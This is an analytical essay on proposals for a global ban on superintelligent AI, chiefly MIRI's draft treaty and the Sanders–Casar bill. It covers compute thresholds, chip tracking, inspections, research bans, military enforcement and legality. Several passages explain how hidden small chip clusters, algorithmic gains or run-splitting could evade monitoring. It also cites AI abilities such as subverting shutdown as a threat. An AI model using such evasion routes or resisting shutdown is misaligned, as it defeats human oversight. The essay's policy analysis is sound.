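# A global ban on AI development led by the United States and its allies: would it work, and would it be lawful?

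## What a global ban would prohibit, and the legal questions it raises

A global ban on AI development would forbid anyone, in any country, from building the most capable AI systems. No country has enacted one, though the idea has moved from open letters into draft law. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a US bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Sanders was still urging the Senate to act on 2 December, according to Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026). At a summit in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states only to begin discussing a common framework for AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's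 *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

In one version of a global ban, the United States and its allies would stop AI development at home and then try to hold everyone else to the same rule. Whether that could work depends on who builds frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and what they need to build it. The ban's legality depends on what it does and to whom.

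### How developers make a frontier model

AI development produces a very large file of numbers called weights. A developer starts with a neural network, a program in which many small calculating units pass signals to one another. Each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, the network processes enormous quantities of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote, the main stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Developers then refine the model by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can verify as correct. Anyone with a copy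 of the finished weights and the network's design can run the AI on suitable computers without repeating the training.

People who want a measurable legal limit usually choose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and finds that the compute behind frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100 in common training arithmetic, would need about 16,000 years for a run of that size, while 100,000 such chips at full speed would need about two months. Training on that scale requires buildings, power lines and funding that inspectors can look for.

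A limit on compute has gaps, though. The run that produces a named model is only the last step, after experiments, the production of artificial training data, and models that the company never releases, as Denain and Wu (2026) show in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Better algorithms also reduce the compute a developer needs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that held for five years, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 4×10²³. A developer can also save most of the effort by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some researchers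 have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

### Where the developers and the chips are

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, also known as xAI) as the developers with the most computing capacity in 2025 and 2026. All five are American, though Epoch has so far studied American firms more closely than Chinese ones. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. An American ban would therefore affect a handful of developers and cloud companies, all of which are easy to find and have lawyers who could contest it.

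*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American frontier developers with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47. The same article estimates that Chinese models were three to six months behind as of September 2026, and that the lag could grow to perhaps nine months if American companies block distillation of their models.

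Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro online on 4 November 2026. The file is about 1.56 terabytes, and running it takes a server with around eight Nvidia cards, as CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026) explains. A home computer cannot run it, but a university or a mid-sized firm can easily afford the hardware. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the Chinese developer Z.ai, stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can open a closed model later, but nobody can close a model once it is open. The developer cannot see what users do with their copies, and users can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. A ban that began in 2027 could at best stop Kimi's successors, because copies of the current model would remain in use.

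However, whether to release a model's weights is a business decision, and companies change their minds. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* reports that Alibaba promised in August 2026 to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, but three months later offered its successor, Qwen4-Max Preview, by subscription only and announced no plan to release its weights.

America's allies have their own AI developers. Mistral, in France, is the best known in Europe, and South Korean and Canadian companies also train general-purpose models. A ban led by the United States and its allies would therefore require the French government to shut down work it has encouraged.

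The allies matter even more for chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the leading AI chips, but Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Japanese firms supply other production equipment and many of the chemicals and silicon wafers. Samsung and SK Hynix, in South Korea, make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Each of these governments could restrict the supply of advanced chips to the rest of the world, and the United States would need their cooperation to restrict it thoroughly. China has a partial substitute in Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei says they could run Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro from the day it was released, though running a model is less demanding than training one.

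### Why some people want a ban, and why others reject it

The best-known call for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, released the statement on 22 October 2025, and more than 71,000 people have since signed it. According to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, the signatories include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, as did political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers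 and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, cites a US poll that the institute released with the statement, in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

The signatories do not all want the same thing. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, says in the same release that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) calls for governments to legislate now rather than wait for another warning shot.

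Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, give the reasoning behind the stronger position. A model's behaviour emerges from training, and engineers cannot read its goals from its weights or set them directly. If a system more capable than people turned out to have the wrong goals, people might not get a chance to correct the mistake. Nobody knows how much more training would produce such a system, so a ban has to halt training well before that point. This matters for the law because the ban would then cover work that companies already do every day, as well as systems that nobody has built.

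Opponents of a ban doubt the danger, object to losing AI's benefits, or expect rivals to cheat. McBride and Thierer (2025) make all three arguments in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*. They expect large gains from AI in medicine, science and defence, argue that AI is unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats, and predict that China would use any American restraint to catch up or pull ahead. Their claim about weapons now looks weaker. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make such weapons. But a ban would forgo real benefits, as Scher and colleagues concede, and they also concede that the United States would lose its lead.

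The most widely held argument against slowing down is that China could overtake the democracies, and even some people who want to slow down accept it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds that democracies can slow by no more than their lead over authoritarian states. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, answers that nobody in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough, so the fear of losing serves as a permanent excuse not to slow down. Industry is also divided. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press on.

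### Building at home, supplying outsiders, building abroad

Under Article I of MIRI's full treaty draft (2025), each party would refrain from building ASI and stop anyone in its jurisdiction from building it. Only parties could own chips that might lead to ASI. Each party would also assist, or at least not impede, measures to "dissuade and prevent" development in states outside the treaty. These are legally separate acts and raise different objections.

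A government has clear authority over people who develop AI within its borders, but banning their work would first raise free-speech questions, because engineers make a model by writing code and the model produces text. In the United States, those questions fall under the First Amendment. McBride and Thierer warn that an accord limiting what AI systems can do might also limit speech. ITIF's *A Global Declaration on Free and Open AI*, which some twenty think tanks signed, asks governments not to restrict the building and sharing of models at all. A government could answer that it is regulating a dangerous industrial process, not opinions. That answer is fairly good for a cap on the number of chips in a data centre. It is much weaker for a rule against publishing research, which Scher and colleagues think a ban needs because better algorithms would otherwise make the cap ineffective.

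Countries that join the ban could refuse to supply outsiders, meaning states that have not joined and developers based in them, with what they need to build AI. The usual tool is an export control, a rule that requires government permission to send goods, software or technology abroad or to foreigners. It would not prohibit outsiders from building AI with whatever else they can get. The first legal objection comes from trade law. Members of the World Trade Organization have promised, with many qualifications, not to block trade in goods (under GATT) or services (under GATS). A chip is a good, and paid access to a model over the internet looks like a service. Both agreements contain an exception for measures that protect a state's essential security interests, and even the ITIF declaration accepts export limits that "legitimate security concerns" make necessary. The dispute is therefore about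 how broadly to interpret "security" and who gets to decide.

Forbidding outsiders to build is a larger step. An American statute that made it an offence for Mistral's engineers in Paris to start a large training run would be extraterritorial, meaning that it would govern conduct outside the territory of the state that made it. International law lets a state make rules for its own territory and its own citizens, but a rule for foreigners acting abroad needs some further link, such as serious harm at home. Supporters of a ban could point to such harm, since they believe ASI built anywhere threatens everyone. But this harm is a forecast, and the foreign government may not believe it. Even if the law were valid, American police could not make arrests in Paris, so the United States would have to act through things it controls, such as chips, banks and access to its market.

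In practice governments mix these powers. When the US stops a Dutch factory from selling a machine to China because the machine contains American parts, it both denies China supplies and controls what a company does in the Netherlands.

### With China or without it

A ban by the United States and its allies alone would leave out the strongest group of rivals and their open-weight models. It would then depend mostly on refusing supplies and forbidding foreign development, and China is well able to retaliate against both. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might take about six months to reach today's frontier. They do not claim to know how long it would take to get from there to ASI. Chinese progress might also slow once the Americans stopped, because distillation needs a stronger model to copy and cannot by itself advance the frontier.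 How much Chinese developers have gained from distillation is disputed, and several of them deny relying on it.

If China joined, it would enforce the ban on its own companies under its own law, and the United States would not need to apply American statutes to them. The countries still outside the ban would be weaker and would have fewer places to buy chips. MIRI's draft assumes such a coalition, led by the United States and China, and its drafters expect the two to bring in nearly every other state by persuasion or pressure. They think that without worldwide enforcement, even a US–China deal would last only a couple of years before another developer undermined it. They also admit that the political will does not exist. Chinese membership would not resolve the free-speech objection, since a treaty cannot override the US Constitution.

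### The proposals and precedents

No global ban exists, so the evidence has to come from texts that propose one and from measures that have already achieved part of what a ban would do. MIRI's draft treaty can be used to test whether written rules could cover every developer. The Sanders–Casar bill can be used to test how much of such a ban one legislature can enact and what it must leave to diplomacy.

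The precedents are useful because each met resistance from a company that sued, a rival that found another supplier, or an ally that refused to go along. But none of the governments involved believed it was preventing human extinction, and courts and allies might yield more to one that did. US and allied controls on AI chips since 2022 are evidence of whether refusing supplies slows a determined rival. An order of June 2026 applied the same tool to models, cutting foreigners off from two made by Anthropic. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, expects it to push some countries towards Chinese open models. The export controls on encryption software in the 1990s bear on whether a state can contain code, and whether publishing code is speech. xAI's lawsuits against California and Colorado raise the speech question directly for AI developers. The World Trade Organization's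 ruling on the American ban on online gambling helps show how much room trade law leaves for a prohibition that a government defends on moral grounds. Washington's orders to its allies' companies not to supply a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, and not to trade with Cuba, show what happened when it imposed rules on people abroad.

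## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty and the problem of covering every developer

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, came out on 18 November 2025. It has fifteen articles, with notes on the drafters' reasons and the older treaties they drew on. Scher and colleagues offer it as an example for governments to rework, and they call many of its numbers guesses. But it is detailed enough that one can pick a developer, inside or outside the member countries, and check whether any article would stop that developer from building ASI.

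The draft treaty is modelled mainly on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. That treaty generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear powers, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea signed, left and built them too. Scher and colleagues believe that the world, which has survived those four failures, might not survive one with ASI, so their treaty would have to cover developers more completely than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has covered states that build nuclear weapons.

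### What developers in member countries could train

Article IV would bar anyone in a member country from training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP of compute. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report the run in advance to the treaty's technical agency, give the agency's staff access to the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10²² FLOP, developers would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, and the agency could exempt specialised work such as medical software or self-driving cars.

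The draft treaty limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP. This lower limit is meant to let governments forbid anyone to substantially improve open-weight models already in circulation.

The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is low; Grok 4's training run was about 500 times larger. Scher and colleagues give about 3×10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and about 5×10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. A ban at this level would therefore reach many more companies than the handful at the frontier. The drafters would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They limited compute instead because a developer can calculate it in advance and an inspector can check the figure.

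Article II defines ASI as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No prosecutor could prove that about a model that does not exist yet, so the same article adds a presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build ASI. The definitions do not settle whether several runs on the same model count together toward those limits. A developer might try to split a large run into small ones, and a final text would have to prevent that.

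### What 16 chips can do, and what 320 can do

Nobody can see FLOP from outside a building, but inspectors can count chips. Under Article V, any group of AI chips with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to sit in a site that the government has declared and that inspectors can monitor. How well this supports the compute limits depends on a simple sum:

training time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

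MIRI's *Summary* describes 16 H100s as roughly what a well-funded university lab owns. Suppose each chip has a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second but averages 40% of that (its utilisation), because it spends part of its time waiting for data. Together, the 16 chips would do 6.4×10¹⁵ operations a second. The lab would reach the monitoring limit of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days. It would take about five years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the lab would probably replace its chips before then.

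Scher and colleagues get shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, by assuming 50% utilisation and FP8, a coarser number format in which an H100 works about twice as fast. Under Article II, each FP8 operation would count in full, so a developer could not use the format to stay under the limit.

Few people would wait two years, let alone five, for a training run to finish. To finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, a developer needs about 320 H100s. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 at about $500,000 in 2025, so 320 would cost about $10 million, plus the building, networking and electricity. Under their faster assumptions, 130 chips costing $4 million would be enough. Many start-ups and almost any government could afford that, so price alone would not enforce the ban. Inspectors would have to find the chips, and the table shows the same calculation alongside the drafters'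 opinion of how hard that is.

| H100s in one place | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Price of the chips | How hard they are to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | $0.5 million | Difficult |
| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months | $3 million | Starts to get difficult |
| 320 | 22 hours | 90 days | $10 million | Unclear or difficult |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | $31 million | Unclear |
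| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | $310 million | Probably easy |

### Finding the chips and checking their use

Large sites are easy to find because of their power supply. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and the substations and power lines are visible in satellite images. But 320 chips need only about 224 kilowatts, which would not be unusual for an ordinary commercial building. To find sites of that size, governments would have to rely on compulsory registration, sales records, interviews with technicians, informers and police stings.

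In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) said he was unsure whether this would work for small data centres. That version set the limit at 8 H100s. The published limit is 16, partly because lower limits are harder to enforce, so it reflects what inspectors might be able to find as well as what would be safe.

Under Article VI, inspectors would track each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, and factories that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. Scher guessed that about three factories make nearly all of these chips. Existing chips are harder to track because buyers have already spread them around the world, partly through smuggling.

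The draft's timetable is also inconsistent. Article V gives governments 120 days to locate every group of more than 16 H100s and move it into declared sites. An appendix gives them until day 10 for groups above 1,000, until day 100 for those above 100, and two years for the rest. On the draft's own assumptions, someone with 320 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 37 days, long before the deadline for finding those chips. One such run would do little harm, since the resulting model would probably be weaker than models anyone can already download. The danger would come from an owner who stayed hidden for years and used better methods for each run.

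Inspectors would also have to check what the chips in declared sites are doing. One method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips training a large model together constantly exchange corrections to its weights, while separate groups answering users' questions hardly need to communicate. Slower connections would therefore prevent efficient training but still let the chips serve users. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of an operator's declared work and compare the results. Scher described this research as early-stage, and the first method would fail if engineers learned to train well over slow connections. Chips that report on their own use would be more convenient, but a government that owns the chips might tamper with them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chips that could resist this. Until then, they propose keeping inspectors on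 site and switching off any chips whose use nobody can verify.

### Better algorithms and the ban on research

Even with perfect inspection, a fixed limit on compute would become less effective over time, because better algorithms achieve the same results with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly reduction in the compute needed, which is an average for past language models. The true rate is uncertain, and it strongly affects how long a limit would remain useful. Over three years, a threefold yearly reduction compounds to 27-fold, and a sixfold one to 216-fold.

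At the threefold rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would produce a model that takes 2.7×10²⁵ FLOP today, well above the 10²⁵ that GPT-4 was the first model to exceed. At the sixfold rate, the same run would produce a model that takes about 2.2×10²⁶ FLOP today, nearly half the compute used to train Grok 4. Developers could train a model as good as Grok 4 within the 10²⁴ limit after about five and a half years at the threefold rate, or three and a half at the sixfold rate.

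The effect on small sites is worse. If the compute needed to train a model falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 3.7×10²² FLOP in three years. Sixteen chips outside any monitored site could train it in 67 days, though doing so without approval would still be illegal. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, the model would take 4.6×10²¹ FLOP, which is below the monitoring limit, and a developer could train it on those 16 chips in eight days without breaking any rule.

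The treaty's technical agency could lower the limits. Its director could do so immediately, but the change would last only 30 days unless the American and Chinese governments agreed to it. If the agency divided the 16-chip limit by 27, however, it would have to monitor individual H100 chips, and eventually people's home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do that and think it would be wrong to try.

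This is why MIRI's draft does more than cap compute, although a cap alone would be much simpler. Article VIII also restricts research that would make general-purpose models substantially better or cheaper to train, methods for training across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The agency would allow some of this work under monitoring and prohibit the rest. Members could not fund, teach, host or publish prohibited research, which raises free-speech problems in the United States. The restrictions would also apply abroad, and MIRI wants people who move to a country outside the treaty to do banned research to know that they risk arrest.

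If the research ban worked, algorithms would improve more slowly than in the calculations above. But it is doubtful that the ban could work, as the drafters largely admit. They count about 5,000 researchers at the leading AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and 70,000 people who attend the main conferences. Governments could interview many of them, place auditors in companies and protect whistleblowers. However, millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and research on a new method may need only a few people with ordinary computers. Scher said that verifying the research ban was one of the plan's weak points. He worried that both the United States and China might quietly move some chips and a few top scientists into a secret project.

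Interviews also become less useful as AI systems do more of the research. Inspectors would then have to check how people use existing models, which is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to require such checks. That judgement is now more than a year old, and they argue that every delay makes the treaty harder to enforce.

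### What countries outside the treaty would face

A country that refuses to join accepts none of these limits. To deal with such countries, Article I provides that each member "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures by other Parties to dissuade and prevent" the development of ASI "by and within non-Party states and jurisdictions". This duty is weak because the word "or" lets a member comply by standing aside while others act. France, for example, would not have to help the United States sabotage a data centre in a non-member country, but it could not obstruct the operation if it was "reasonable", a word that Article I does not define.

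The duties on trade are stricter. Under Article VI, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to anyone outside the treaty. They would also need authorisation to sell outsiders any other chip made on a 28-nanometre or finer process. Ordinary phones and laptops contain such chips, so this rule could amount to anything from a tracking system to an embargo on modern electronics, depending on how freely the agency granted permission. Outsiders could still rent AI chips in member countries over the internet, and inspectors would monitor those chips for banned training. Scher and colleagues say that members could end this access too.

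MIRI proposes further penalties, including import bans on AI services from outside the treaty, sanctions, and limits on raw materials. It also proposes rewards for joining, such as access to members' computing centres and help with the cost of monitoring. The rewards would matter most to small countries, which would find monitoring expensive and are unlikely to develop AI anyway. A country with its own chips and ambitious companies has more reason to stay out. Its companies would avoid the costs of compliance, and researchers who lost their work elsewhere might move there. Scher points out that the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had a far smaller industry to overcome.

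*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page by the drafters' colleagues on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the more basic answer that a government that understood the danger would not want to build ASI, because its own leaders would die too. This is a good reply if ASI is close to certain to kill everyone. But the same page concedes that a country might take the gamble if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of extinction. Scher and colleagues' case for the treaty rests largely on a 10% risk, which they say many experts accept and no government should tolerate. A government could accept that estimate and still prefer the gamble, so the argument that nobody would want to defect needs much more agreement about the danger than the argument for a treaty does.

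### Cyberattacks and military force

Article XII authorises Protective Actions against a country that persists. A member would need credible evidence that someone is trying to build ASI, or is about to. Except in emergencies, it would first try measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips, or destroy AI hardware by military force. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to state publicly what it was attacking and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the action to annex territory or overthrow a government.

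These safeguards leave the first decision to the attacker, because the treaty's governing council would review an action but would not have to approve it beforehand. The presumption in Article II also considerably lowers the threshold for action. An outsider that trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which already exists, would break the 10²⁴ limit and so count as trying to build ASI. A missile strike would hardly be proportionate, but each government would judge that for itself, possibly in a hurry.

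The members would promise one another not to treat such actions as aggression. That promise would not bind a country outside the treaty, because a treaty cannot remove the rights of a state that has not joined it. The draft treaty relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and many governments and lawyers reject a right to strike first at a danger that is still developing. A strike would therefore be hard to defend in law unless it was authorised by the Security Council, where China and Russia have vetoes.

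Critics can reasonably say that this part of the treaty could start a war. Scher and colleagues answer that states will act against a mortal threat whatever a treaty says, and that clear rules make misjudgements less likely. *If Anyone Builds It* goes further and says that saving humanity would justify even a war. Their precedents include Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the two countries' air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that powerful states sometimes attack dangerous programmes abroad. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. North Korea, which has them, has faced sanctions instead of strikes and has kept its weapons, so the threat of force is most believable against countries that are unlikely to build ASI first.

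### Why the drafters want China inside

China could defy the treaty more easily than any other country, so the drafters make it a founding member. They expect a pause by the United States alone to gain about six months, which was the gap between American and Chinese models in 2025, and a US–China deal without global enforcement to gain a couple of years. Both figures are rough, but they are why the drafters want both China's membership and global enforcement, which is supposed to make the halt last for decades if necessary.

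China would get a large share of control in return. The governing council would at first consist only of the United States and China and would decide by consensus. The two could choose to admit other countries to the council, and they could amend the treaty without any other member's consent. Sales of chipmaking equipment between members would need both American and Chinese approval, so ASML could not ship a machine to Samsung in South Korea if Beijing objected. Taiwan would probably not be a formal member. Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections under a special arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

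Allies of the United States might well refuse such terms. The broader objection is that the treaty would concentrate power and create tools for authoritarian rule, since governments would track chips and researchers and decide which research is legal. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but reply that an uncontrolled race is worse, because if someone built an ASI that obeys orders, perhaps one to ten people would control it. That comparison may persuade someone who expects ASI soon, but it would not satisfy a French or Korean government that wants a vote on the rules. The drafters could meet that demand by giving allies seats on the council, though this would slow decisions.

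China might also cheat. McBride and Thierer, who wrote ten months before the draft appeared, argue that states break their promises when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that no AI safety agreement will ever bind illiberal governments. They also doubt that any country would give inspectors the deep access to models, data and code that monitoring requires. The drafters tried not to rely on trust. American and Chinese inspectors would work in each other's data centres, both countries would keep spying on each other, and whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. Inspectors would mostly check chips and training runs, which is easier than judging whether a finished model is safe. But they would still see all the code and data for any run above 10²² FLOP, so the objection about access still applies to those runs.

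The procedure for surprise inspections has a more serious flaw. Under Article X, a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the council had approved the inspection by consensus. As long as the council consists of the United States and China, each could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. MIRI's version would work against smaller countries, but if the United States suspected a secret Chinese project and China refused an inspection, the United States would have only its own intelligence and the measures in Article XII, which it would be using against a nuclear power.

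### If only the United States and its allies joined

Without China, the treaty would lose even these imperfect checks. Inspectors would have no access to Chinese data centres, so the United States would have to estimate Chinese computing capacity from satellites, spies and trade records. Chinese factories would keep making AI chips, and China could sell chips or computing time to other countries that the members had cut off. MIRI says that outsiders would find it virtually impossible to make the most advanced AI hardware, but it is describing a coalition that includes China.

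The allies could still refuse to supply China with the best chips and chipmaking machines. MIRI says that a treaty can work without every country if its members control chip production. An allied treaty would nearly meet that condition for the most advanced chips, though China's own production is an important exception. The time gained would depend on how much the loss of supplies slowed Chinese developers. The six-month estimate does not cover this, because it is for an American pause, not an attempt to hold China back.

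Under a ban without China, American and allied companies could not train models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, while Chinese companies could train models hundreds of times larger if they had the chips. MIRI warns that when only some countries join, the most cautious developers slow down while the reckless ones race ahead, which makes a catastrophe or a war more likely. By that reasoning, the allies should not adopt MIRI's limits without China unless they are confident they can restrict its supply of chips enough to keep it from overtaking them.

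## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act proposed in the US Congress in 2026

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would immediately stop advanced AI development in the United States but rely on diplomacy to stop it elsewhere, which would create the risk that MIRI's drafters see in a partial halt. Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and released the text on 23 September.

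### A permanent ban and a pause with no end date

The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence. It would also pause work on less capable but still "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that AI counts as "advanced" if it was trained with 10²⁵ or more operations.

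That threshold is ten times MIRI's limit and about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. To reach it in 90 days, a developer would need about 3,200 H100s at 40% utilisation, which would cost roughly $100 million. University labs, most start-ups and a company training a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 could therefore carry on. The pause would stop the large American developers, since Grok 4's training run used about 50 times the threshold. But if algorithmic progress continues at its threefold annual rate, in about three and a half years a developer could match Grok 4 without crossing the threshold. The sponsors' summaries mention no limits on research or chip ownership like those in MIRI's draft.

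The pause could last a long time. The Department of Homeland Security opened in March 2003, four months after Congress created it, but it mostly took over existing agencies. The AI department would have to recruit scarce specialists and write rules from scratch, and federal rulemaking often takes more than a year. The Senate would also have to confirm the department's head, so senators who liked the pause could prolong it by refusing. A president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and issue weak rules.

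Once the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor frontier systems and supervise both the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown, and the destruction of any ASI.

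People who broke or tried to get around the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains that this means dissolving the company, cancelling its charter and ending its business for good. A court seems very unlikely to close Google's search engine and email because Google DeepMind trained a model without permission, so the prison terms would probably deter large companies more than the threat of dissolution.

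### Which systems would count as superintelligence

The sponsors described ASI in three different ways within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar dated 3 September, set the lowest threshold for what counts as ASI. Sanders's office used different wording the same day in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, set a higher threshold, in wording close to Stan's account of the bill itself. Each version had two tests, and a system that met either one would be illegal.

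| Document | Test of general ability | Test of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | Can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" | Can disempower humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government |
| Press release, 3 September | Can "surpass human intelligence" | Can overthrow human governments, or has abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands" |
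| Press release, 23 September | "Exceeds" human performance "across most domains" | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

The difference between "match" and "exceed" could decide whether a model already on sale is legal. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that most people could not solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), tested the model on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% when run with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's features for managing the model's working context.

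Under the summary of 3 September, a prosecutor could make a reasonable case that Astra is ASI. It is better than nearly everyone at mathematics and, with the right software, about matches people on the puzzles. The summary also covers any system that someone can "easily" modify to reach the human level, and adding software may well count. If a court agreed, OpenAI would have to withdraw Astra, and the department would supervise its destruction.

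Under the release of 23 September, Astra is probably legal. The prosecutor would have to show that the model beats people in most cognitive domains, and matching them on puzzles would no longer be enough. But there is no agreed list of these domains. Mathematics could be one domain or twenty, and a list might or might not include managing a team or calming an angry customer. Neither version specifies which humans to compare the model with. Astra may well beat the average adult in most subjects that can be tested in writing, but it would do much worse against the best specialist in each.

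This matters because the US Constitution requires a criminal law to give people fair notice of what it forbids. A vague law also lets officials choose whom to prosecute. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because judges had to guess how dangerous a typical version of a crime would be. But the court accepted that a law can use a loose standard, such as "substantial risk", when a jury applies it to what a defendant actually did. The government could therefore argue that jurors would be judging a real model and its test results.

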